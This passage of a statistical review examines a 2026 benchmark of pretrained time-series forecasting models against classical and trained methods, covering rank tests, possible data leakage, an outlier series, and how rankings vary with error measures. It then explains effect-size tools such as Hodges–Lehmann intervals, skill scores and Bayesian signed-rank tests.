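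The data form seven groups from five domains, and each series within a group is one observation. The study ranks the methods on each series, applies the Friedman test and draws Nemenyi intervals around the average ranks. The last three columns of the table show the lowest mean MASE among methods of each kind.

| Group | Series | Forecast length | Best average rank | Pretrained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
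|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | TimesFM-3 (4.58) | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | TimesFM-3 (4.89) | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | Moirai-2 (5.15) | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather | 300 | 48 hours | Chronos-2 (5.48) | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality | 379 | 48 hours | TimesFM-3 (5.68) | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
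| Danish electricity | 46 | 48 hours | Theta (5.04) | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
| Exchange rates | 29 | 14 days | TimesFM-2.5 (5.93) | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

According to the study, pretrained models perform best on the first five groups, Theta outperforms them on electricity, and no method differs from the seasonal naive forecast on exchange rates.

In all five groups where a pretrained model leads, it is ahead of all four classical methods by more than the critical difference. On Wikipedia it is also significantly ahead of the three methods trained on the dataset. On weather and air quality, its lead over N-BEATS is smaller than the critical difference, and N-BEATS's mean MASE is only about 5% higher than the best pretrained model's on weather and 1% higher on air quality. Someone willing to train a neural network on their own air quality data would gain almost no accuracy from using a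 pretrained one instead.

On electricity, Theta leads TimesFM-3 by 0.66 in average rank, well below the critical difference of about 2.7. With 13 methods, it would take about 765 series for a gap that small to be significant. The Friedman test does reject the null hypothesis for this group, but two-thirds of its statistic comes from the poor results of LSTM and the seasonal naive forecast. "Lost" is therefore too strong, and the study says elsewhere that the result gives no evidence of an advantage for pretrained models but does not prove a deficit.

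On exchange rates, the published average ranks give a Friedman statistic of 17.3, below the critical value of 21.0 (p = 0.14), so the test does not detect a difference among the 13 methods. The seasonal naive forecast has the fourth-best average rank. These results would be expected if exchange rates behave much like random walks. But with 29 series, the test could also miss moderate differences, since two methods' average ranks must differ by about 3.4 places to be significantly different.

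### How far the wins can be generalised

All the forecasts in a group start on the same date, so the hourly groups cover only 1 and 2 January. The 46 electricity series come from one country and share a public holiday and probably much of the same weather, so they are not 46 independent observations. A method that forecasts New Year's Day well could do well on many of them at once.

The series also support conclusions only about their own domains. Testing whether pretrained models do better on new kinds of data would mean treating each domain as one observation, and the study has only five domains, too few for a signed-rank test to reach significance.

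The choice of methods may also exaggerate some of the gaps in average rank. Six of the 13 methods are pretrained and tend to rank near one another, which can push the methods below them further down, as the weaker variants did in the earlier example. The study's signed-rank tests against each group's leader would avoid most of this problem, but it does not report the results.

Hyndman warns that papers on pretrained models often compare them with poorly implemented classical methods. The classical methods here come from a standard software package, but some of the competing models still look weak. LightGBM's mean MASE on weekly Wikipedia data is 3.77, more than twice the seasonal naive forecast's 1.64. On *fev-bench*, its errors were clearly lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. AutoETS produced such extreme forecast ranges on two Wikipedia groups that its score on those groups was around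 10¹⁴.

### The release date of TimesFM-3

TimesFM-3 could have trained on the test data, because almost all of it already existed when Google released the model. The study wrongly states that all six pretrained models were published before 1 January 2026, which would have ruled this out.

Google Research's documentation for TimesFM-3, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 and Google search data up to the end of 2022 among the model's training data. It also lists synthetic data and the training collection that accompanies GIFT-Eval, minus the datasets that overlap with *fev-bench*. TimesFM-3 probably had not seen the test data, but this conclusion is based on Google's description of the training data, not on the model's release date.

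The main result for daily and weekly Wikipedia data, that a pretrained model comes first, would hold without TimesFM-3. Removing one method can improve another's average rank by at most one place, and the best method that is not pretrained is more than one place behind TimesFM-2.5 in both groups.

### Checking the groups of tied methods

The published average ranks add up to 91 in every group, apart from rounding, as they should for 13 methods. The sets of tied methods are harder to reproduce. The multiplier q for 13 methods is 3.313, so the critical difference is 3.313 × √(13 × 14/(6n)). The table compares how many methods are within that distance of the leader with how many the study's text describes as tied with the leader.

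| Group | Critical difference | Tied by the formula | Tied according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.82 | 3 | 2 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 0.82 | 2 | 2 |
| Weather | 1.05 | 6 | 5 |
| Electricity | 2.69 | 10 | 6 |
| Exchange rates | 3.39 | 12 | 12 |

For electricity, every method except LSTM and the seasonal naive forecast is tied with Theta under the formula. The study counts six tied methods, which would require a threshold between 1.85 and 2.05 places. That count contradicts the study's own statement that no pretrained model differs significantly from Theta. AutoARIMA has a better average rank than three of the six pretrained models, so if all six are tied with Theta, AutoARIMA must be too, for a total of at least seven. The study cites Demšar for its intervals but gives no formula that would explain the discrepancy.

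All five wins over classical methods hold under the larger thresholds, but for weather, N-BEATS is now also tied. At these thresholds, no two pretrained models differ significantly outside the Wikipedia groups, and TimesFM-3 is not significantly better than TimesFM-2.5 in any of the seven groups.

### One series that changed an average by millions

The electricity group originally had 47 series. One recorded hydroelectric generation in a part of Denmark that has almost none, and every value was zero except for a single reading of 0.000001. That reading causes two errors in the seasonal naive forecast that MASE uses for scaling, one when it appears and one a day later when the forecast repeats it. Averaged over about 2,000 hours, these errors give a denominator of about 10⁻⁹.

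On one series, two neural networks predicted small positive amounts instead of exactly zero. The MASE denominator for that series was one billionth, so an average error of 0.4 units gives a MASE of 400 million. The two networks scored about 400 million and 60 million on it, which raised their mean MASE over all 47 series to roughly 9 million and 1 million, although their errors on the other series were unremarkable.

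The rank-based conclusion was the same with and without this series. One series among 47 can change a method's average rank by at most 12/47, or about a quarter of a place, however large its error is.

The study then removed the series under a general rule that excludes any series with fewer than three distinct past values. Adding an exclusion after seeing the results is usually risky, but here the ranks lead to the same conclusion with or without it. The mean MASE figures for electricity, however, are usable only with the exclusion.

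### Familiar kinds of data

Pretrained models have their largest advantage on Wikipedia page views, where the best of them has a mean MASE 17% to 28% lower than the best classical method's. Page views make up most of the data that Google used to train the original TimesFM. The test data are new, but a model trained on years of page views may have learned how such series typically behave.

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* first examined whether properties of the series explain the advantage. Strong seasonality does not explain it, since the Wikipedia series have almost none at the tested period and the weather series have the most. Unpredictability does not explain it either, because exchange rates score as high as Wikipedia on the study's measure of it but show no advantage.

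The study then ranked only the six pretrained models against each other. On Wikipedia, the TimesFM models rank 0.53 places better on average than the Chronos models. In the other four domains, the difference is 0.09 places. All the models forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series alone cannot explain why one family does better.

A Mann–Whitney test comparing the TimesFM advantage on the 1,500 Wikipedia series with its advantage on the 754 others gives a p-value below 0.00001. This rank-sum test is appropriate because the two sets of series are not paired. The effect is small, however. When one series is picked at random from each set, the TimesFM advantage is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

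The p-value is good evidence that Wikipedia differs from the other domains in this study, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the cause. Only one domain is familiar, and TimesFM could be better at page views for some other reason. The study calls its finding an association and argues that a decisive test would need several domains that are in one model's training data but not in another's. Few developers describe their training data well enough to make such a test possible.

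### The M3 competition

Koning and colleagues tested the findings of the M3 competition by comparing each method with the best method and with the average of all the methods. They confirmed that more complex methods were not generally more accurate, but rejected the claim about combined forecasts as unproven.

The 2026 results only partly support that second finding. Large pretrained models lead in five groups, but LightGBM has the worst average rank on weekly and monthly Wikipedia data, and Theta, a simple method more than 25 years old, leads on electricity. The 2026 study does not test the claim about combinations, because it includes none of the simple combinations of classical methods that Hyndman recommends as a baseline.

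Koning and colleagues found that the error measures in M3 were significantly related, so a method that did well on one tended to do well on others. Recent results show that a method's ranking can still change a lot from one measure to another.

### How ranks change with the error measure

On electricity, Theta comes first by average rank and by mean MASE, but TimesFM-3 has a slightly lower weighted quantile loss (0.294 against 0.298), a measure of how well a method forecasts a range of possible outcomes. An 80% prediction interval should contain the actual value 80% of the time. On electricity, Theta's intervals contain it 86% of the time and those of the pretrained models only 62% to 69%. A grid operator who uses the intervals to decide how much reserve power to hold might prefer Theta's because they miss the actual value less often.

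*LiveHouse-TS* shows much larger changes. The benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes occur, and its main results are for June 2026, on the ten of its 17 datasets that had complete data. It ranks 12 methods, and the table gives the average ranks of its eight pretrained models and the seasonal naive forecast. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, also measures the accuracy of forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes.

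| Method | RMSE | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 4.30 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 5.10 | 4.70 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 6.45 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 6.15 | 3.90 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.35 | 10.00 |

Toto-1.0 has the worst average rank of all 12 methods on RMSE, behind even the seasonal naive forecast, but the fifth-best on MAPE. With 12 methods and ten datasets, average ranks must differ by at least 5.27 (the critical difference) to be significantly different. By this measure, Toto-1.0 is significantly worse than four other pretrained models on RMSE. On MAPE, it does not differ significantly from any of those four, and its lead over the seasonal naive forecast barely passes the threshold. The threshold is rough because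 it assumes independent datasets, and two of the ten record air temperature in Shanghai.

On the Bitcoin dataset, Toto-1.0's RMSE is 2.4 times that of Chronos-2, but its MAPE is only about 10% higher. Occasional large misses would produce this pattern. The benchmark's scoring may also contribute, because it uses each model's mean forecast for RMSE and its median forecast for MAPE. These can differ widely when a model assigns some probability to extreme outcomes.

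The CRPS column nearly reverses the RMSE order of the eight pretrained models. *LiveHouse-TS* interprets this as evidence that the leaders of older benchmarks cope poorly with changing conditions, but the underlying scores give reason to doubt that. On Bitcoin, Chronos-2 has the lowest RMSE of any method but a CRPS of 0.112, compared with 0.010 for Toto-1.0. On several datasets, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the classical methods also have CRPS scores around ten times as high as those of the other five pretrained models, and their point forecasts are not bad enough to explain the difference. Another ranking in the same paper, based on a later snapshot and a different way of combining results, puts Chronos-2 first on CRPS. Until someone explains the gap between the two sets of scores, the RMSE and MAPE columns are better evidence of how much the choice of measure affects the rankings.

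Ranks also vary with the sampling frequency. On RMSE, Chronos-Bolt ranks first on data recorded every 10 minutes and eleventh on data recorded every 15 minutes. But each of these frequencies has only one dataset. The 10-minute data are wave heights at an ocean buoy, forecast 72 steps ahead, and the 15-minute data are the flow of the Potomac River, forecast 24 steps ahead. The change in rank could therefore come from the frequency, the forecast length or the difference between waves and rivers.

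## How can the size of a difference be reported?

A p-value depends on the size and consistency of the differences between two methods and on the number of datasets, so it can't measure any one of these alone. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues compare two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on a hepatitis dataset. A t-test on 15 repeated measurements of their accuracy gives a p-value of 0.077, and the same test on all 100 measurements gives 0.048. The extra measurements make the difference in accuracy significant, although it is only 0.2 percentage points.

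Reporting the size of a difference takes a separate estimate, with an interval to show how uncertain it is.

### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the n(n + 1)/2 averages of pairs of differences, where each of the n differences is also paired with itself. The signed-rank statistic is the number of these averages that are positive.

For forecast errors, log ratios are a convenient kind of difference, since the result converts back to a ratio. Averaging two log ratios is the same as taking the geometric mean of the two ratios. These are the ratios for XGBoost and DPE, from the RMSE figures of Bhambu and Dey:

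| Dataset | XGBoost's error divided by DPE's |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.952 |
| Dow Jones | 0.954 |
| Victoria | 1.010 |
| S&P 500 | 1.033 |
| South Australia | 1.321 |
| Tasmania | 1.842 |
| New South Wales | 7.186 |
| Queensland | 22.300 |

The eight datasets give 36 pairs. When their averages are sorted by size, the 18th and 19th are 1.36 (Victoria with Tasmania) and 1.38 (the S&P 500 with Tasmania), so the estimate is 1.37. This means XGBoost's error is typically about 37% higher than DPE's.

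The median of the eight ratios is 1.17, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 1.37, and the geometric mean is 2.09. All three would estimate the same quantity if the log ratios were symmetrically distributed, and the wide gap between them suggests that they are not. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is a compromise between the median and the geometric mean. If XGBoost's error in Queensland were ten times larger, the geometric mean would rise to 2.8, but the Hodges–Lehmann estimate would not change.

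### An interval from the signed-rank test

The signed-rank test also provides a confidence interval for the typical ratio of XGBoost's error to DPE's. Each candidate ratio is tested by dividing all of XGBoost's errors by it and comparing the results with DPE's errors. The interval contains every ratio that the test does not reject.

The interval can be found from the pair averages without testing each candidate. After the division, R+ is the number of pair averages above the candidate and R− is the number below it. With eight datasets, the test rejects a candidate at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is 3 or less, so the interval runs from the fourth-smallest to the fourth-largest average. The smaller sum is 3 or less in 10 of the 256 sign patterns, which gives the interval a confidence level of 1 − 10/256, or about 96%.

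For XGBoost and DPE, the fourth-smallest average is 0.98 (Bitcoin with Victoria) and the fourth-largest is 6.4 (Tasmania with Queensland). The non-significant result is therefore compatible with the two methods having nearly equal errors, but also with XGBoost's errors typically being six times as large as DPE's. The same calculation for two other methods shows that the p-value is a poor guide to the size of a difference.

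| Compared with DPE | p-value | Typical error ratio | 96% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.008 | 2.41 | 1.13 to 6.5 |
| Transformer | 0.008 | 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.38 |
| XGBoost | 0.148 | 1.37 | 0.98 to 6.4 |

XGBoost's estimated disadvantage is larger than the Transformer's even though its p-value is much higher, because its results vary so much more between datasets.

The interval relies on the same assumptions as the test, and the five Australian datasets are related, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The upper limit is also less robust than the estimate. If XGBoost's Queensland error were ten times larger, the upper limit would rise from 6.4 to 17. With five datasets, even the widest possible interval, from the smallest difference to the largest, has a confidence level of only 94%. In R, wilcox.test prints the estimate and the interval when called with `conf.int = TRUE`.

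### Win rates and skill scores on *fev-bench*

Shchur and colleagues report a win rate and a skill score for each pair of models on the 100 tasks of *fev-bench*. If Aᵣ and Bᵣ are the errors of models A and B on task r, and n is the number of tasks, the skill score of A over B is

S = 1 − exp[(1/n) Σ ln(Aᵣ/Bᵣ)].

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a skill score of 20% means that A's error is 20% lower on this average. The formula treats any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01 and any ratio above 100 as 100. One disastrous task out of 100 can therefore raise the geometric mean by at most about 5%, compared with a tie on that task.

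To rank the models overall, the benchmark averages each model's win rates against all the others and calculates its skill score relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The table gives results for some of the 21 models, based on scaled quantile loss, which measures how well a model forecasts a range of possible outcomes.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
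| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Readers can use these skill scores to compare any two models, as long as no ratio reached the limits. Chronos-2's error is 52.7% of the seasonal naive forecast's, and TiRex's is 57.4%. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.918, so Chronos-2's error is about 8% lower than TiRex's. TiRex's error is lower than TimesFM-2.5's by less than 1%.

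The intervals come from a bootstrap. Each of its 1,000 rounds draws 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, keeping all the models' errors on a task together, and recalculates the pairwise measures. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Two models differ significantly if the interval for their win rate excludes 50%, or the interval for their skill score excludes zero. With 100 tasks and no ties, a win rate near 50% has an interval of roughly ten points on either side.

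The intervals separate Chronos-2 from every other model. The intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could come second on a different set of tasks. Each interval covers only one pair of models, so if all 21 models were equally good, chance would still make about ten of the 210 pairs appear to differ. Chance could not explain Chronos-2's lead over all 20 other models, but it could explain an isolated significant difference further down the table.

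### When the two measures disagree

Toto-1.0 has a higher average win rate than TabPFN-TS but a lower skill score, which is possible because narrow and wide wins count equally toward a win rate. Suppose Toto-1.0's error were 5% lower than TabPFN-TS's on 60 of 100 tasks and 11% higher on the other 40. Toto-1.0 would win 60% of the tasks, but its geometric mean error would be about 1% higher, which is close to the actual gap. The average win rates also include results against 19 other models, so they don't show which of the two usually beats the other.

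One likely reason for the split is that TabPFN-TS can use covariates (extra information such as planned promotions), while Toto-1.0 does not use them in this comparison. On the 42 tasks where covariates change over time, using them raises TabPFN-TS's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%, or about 13% less error. Large gains on a minority of tasks raise a skill score more than a win rate.

The order of these two models also depends on the mix of tasks. Toto-1.0 leads on both measures if each of the benchmark's seven domains has equal weight, but TabPFN-TS leads on both if each group of sampling frequencies has equal weight. When developers report that a model trained on a task's dataset, the benchmark replaces the model's result with Chronos-Bolt's. This affects 8 of the 100 tasks for Toto-1.0 and 28 for Moirai-2.0.

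Skill score and win rate diverge more for TabPFN-TS-3, a newer version of TabPFN-TS. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a skill score of 43.1% for TabPFN-TS-3 and 42.6% for TiRex, but average win rates of 73.6% and 83.4%, respectively. TiRex is more likely to beat a randomly chosen rival, even though TabPFN-TS-3 has a very slightly lower average error.

### Newer leaderboard results

According to Jain and Sen, TimesFM-3 has since overtaken Chronos-2 by average rank. Two reports from September 2026 also place it near the top by skill score. *t0* (2026) reports a skill score of 46.7% for its stronger model, behind only TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks its model sixth of 29 methods, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

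Win rates are hard to compare across these reports because they change as the leaderboard grows. The weaker *t0* model has a skill score of 42.2%, the same as TimesFM-2.5 in the earlier table, but its average win rate is 59.6%, compared with 79.6% for TimesFM-2.5. Much of that difference is probably due to stronger models in the later comparison.

*Chronos-2* (2026) adds a third measure, improvability, which is the average gap between a model's error and the lowest error any model achieved on the same task. On scaled quantile loss, it is 3.6% for Chronos-2 and 10.4% for the next-best model. Improvability shows how much a user could gain by choosing the best model for each task, but it depends on which models are compared, since adding a model that wins some tasks raises the improvability of the others.

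A win rate on its own can make a tiny improvement look important. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) changes how Chronos-2 produces long forecasts. On MASE, the new version beats the original on 55% of the *fev-bench* tasks, but the original's error is only 0.2% higher. The win rate is also weak evidence of an improvement, because a 55-to-45 split has a p-value of 0.37 in a sign test.

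### Standardised effect sizes

Some studies divide the difference between two methods by the spread of their results, which gives an effect size without units. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses 101 datasets to compare models that predict numbers from tables of data. It reports an effect size called Akinshin's γ alongside the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. By a common convention, a γ below 0.2 is negligible and one above 0.8 is large. The best model has an average rank of 8.72 and the third-best 11.08, but the effect size between them is negligible.

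Effect-size labels such as "negligible" can mislead because they depend on which spread the difference is divided by. If that spread includes the variation between easy and hard datasets, a method with 10% lower error on every dataset can have a negligible effect size. An error ratio is easier to interpret, and a forecaster can translate it into costs.

### Related tasks and small samples

The bootstrap treats tasks as independent, but *fev-bench* often uses one source at several sampling frequencies. For example, it includes the ETT transformer data at 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly frequencies. Another 15 tasks come from BOOMLET, a collection of measurements from computer systems. Judging by the names in the task list, the 100 tasks come from roughly 40 sources.

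The more similar the results are within a source, the wider the intervals should be. In the extreme case, where two models' error ratio is identical on every task from the same source, the 100 tasks would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the intervals should be more than twice as wide. The real effect is probably much smaller, but it could matter for models as close as TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. Resampling whole sources instead of single tasks would account for this similarity.

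The bootstrap can fail completely when there are few datasets. DPE beats the Transformer on all eight of Bhambu and Dey's datasets, so it also wins every comparison in every resample. The bootstrap interval for its win rate therefore runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. An exact calculation for eight wins out of eight gives an interval of 63% to 100%. Resampling only reuses the observed results, so it can't account for the possibility that DPE would lose on other datasets.

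### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Intervals show which differences are plausible, but not how likely it is that two methods are equally good for practical purposes. Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test to estimate that probability. Demšar, one of the group, had recommended the ordinary test in 2006 but now joins them in arguing that researchers should stop using such tests.

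Their version requires a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers they use one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. The test then works as follows:

1. Add one artificial difference of zero to the n observed differences. It represents the prior, meaning what the researcher assumes before seeing the data.
2. Draw random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, in which each observed difference counts as 1 and the artificial one as 0.5.
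3. For every pair of differences, multiply their two weights. Add the product to one of three totals, depending on whether the pair's average lies inside the region, beyond it in A's favour or beyond it in B's favour.
4. Repeat the draw many times (Benavoli and colleagues use 150,000) and count how often each total is the largest.

These shares are the probabilities that A is practically better, that B is practically better, and that the two are practically equal. The table gives results for four pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets.

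| First and second method | Signed-rank p-value | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48 and J48 graft | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| AODE and J48 | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 |

The first two pairs both have very small p-values, but only the first difference is likely to matter in practice. The second pair, J48 and its variant, differ consistently but by amounts too small to care about. The third pair provides evidence that two methods are practically equal, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

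The 0.956 is the probability that "practically equal" is the most likely of the three outcomes for the average of two randomly chosen differences. It does not mean that the two methods are within one point of each other on 95.6% of datasets.

The Bayesian test estimates the distribution of the differences from the data, so it does not require them to be symmetric. It still assumes that the datasets are independent.

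### Choosing the region and the prior

Benavoli and colleagues consider one percentage point reasonable for classifiers but note that other fields may need a different value. With forecast errors, the choice of value can decide the result. The simpler sign version of their test, which needs only the number of datasets in each category, shows this for DPE and XGBoost.

| Errors count as equal if they are within | DPE better | Practically equal | XGBoost better | Probability that "DPE better" is the most likely outcome |
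|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 datasets | 4 datasets | 0 datasets | 0.43 |
| 3% | 5 datasets | 1 dataset | 2 datasets | 0.85 |

Both thresholds are defensible, and a researcher who tried several could pick the one that gave the most favourable result. It is better to fix the region before seeing the results, and to base it on the smallest improvement that would justify changing methods. A retailer, for instance, could work out how far its forecast errors would have to fall for the savings in stock to cover the cost of a new system.

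The prior matters less when there are many datasets. When Benavoli and colleagues moved the artificial difference from zero to the most extreme positions possible, the probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes varied only between 0.888 and 0.904. With eight datasets, moving the artificial difference from the region to DPE's side raises the probability for DPE in the 5% row above from 0.43 to 0.57.

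The choice of statistical model can have a larger effect than either. Benavoli and colleagues also analyse the same classifiers with a hierarchical model, which accounts for how precisely the difference is measured on each dataset. For AODE and J48, the probability that AODE is practically better falls from 0.91 to 0.46, and the probability that the two are practically equal rises from 0.03 to 0.51. They prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the data, though it is slower. A reader who sees only one of these analyses can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the model.

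Researchers can avoid choosing a prior by comparing the Hodges–Lehmann interval with the region of practical equivalence. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the methods are practically equal, and if it lies entirely outside, the difference is large enough to matter. With a region of 5%, the Transformer's interval of 1.12 to 1.38 lies entirely outside, so DPE's advantage over the Transformer is large enough to matter on these datasets. XGBoost's interval of 0.98 to 6.4 starts inside the region and extends far beyond it, so eight datasets are too few to decide.
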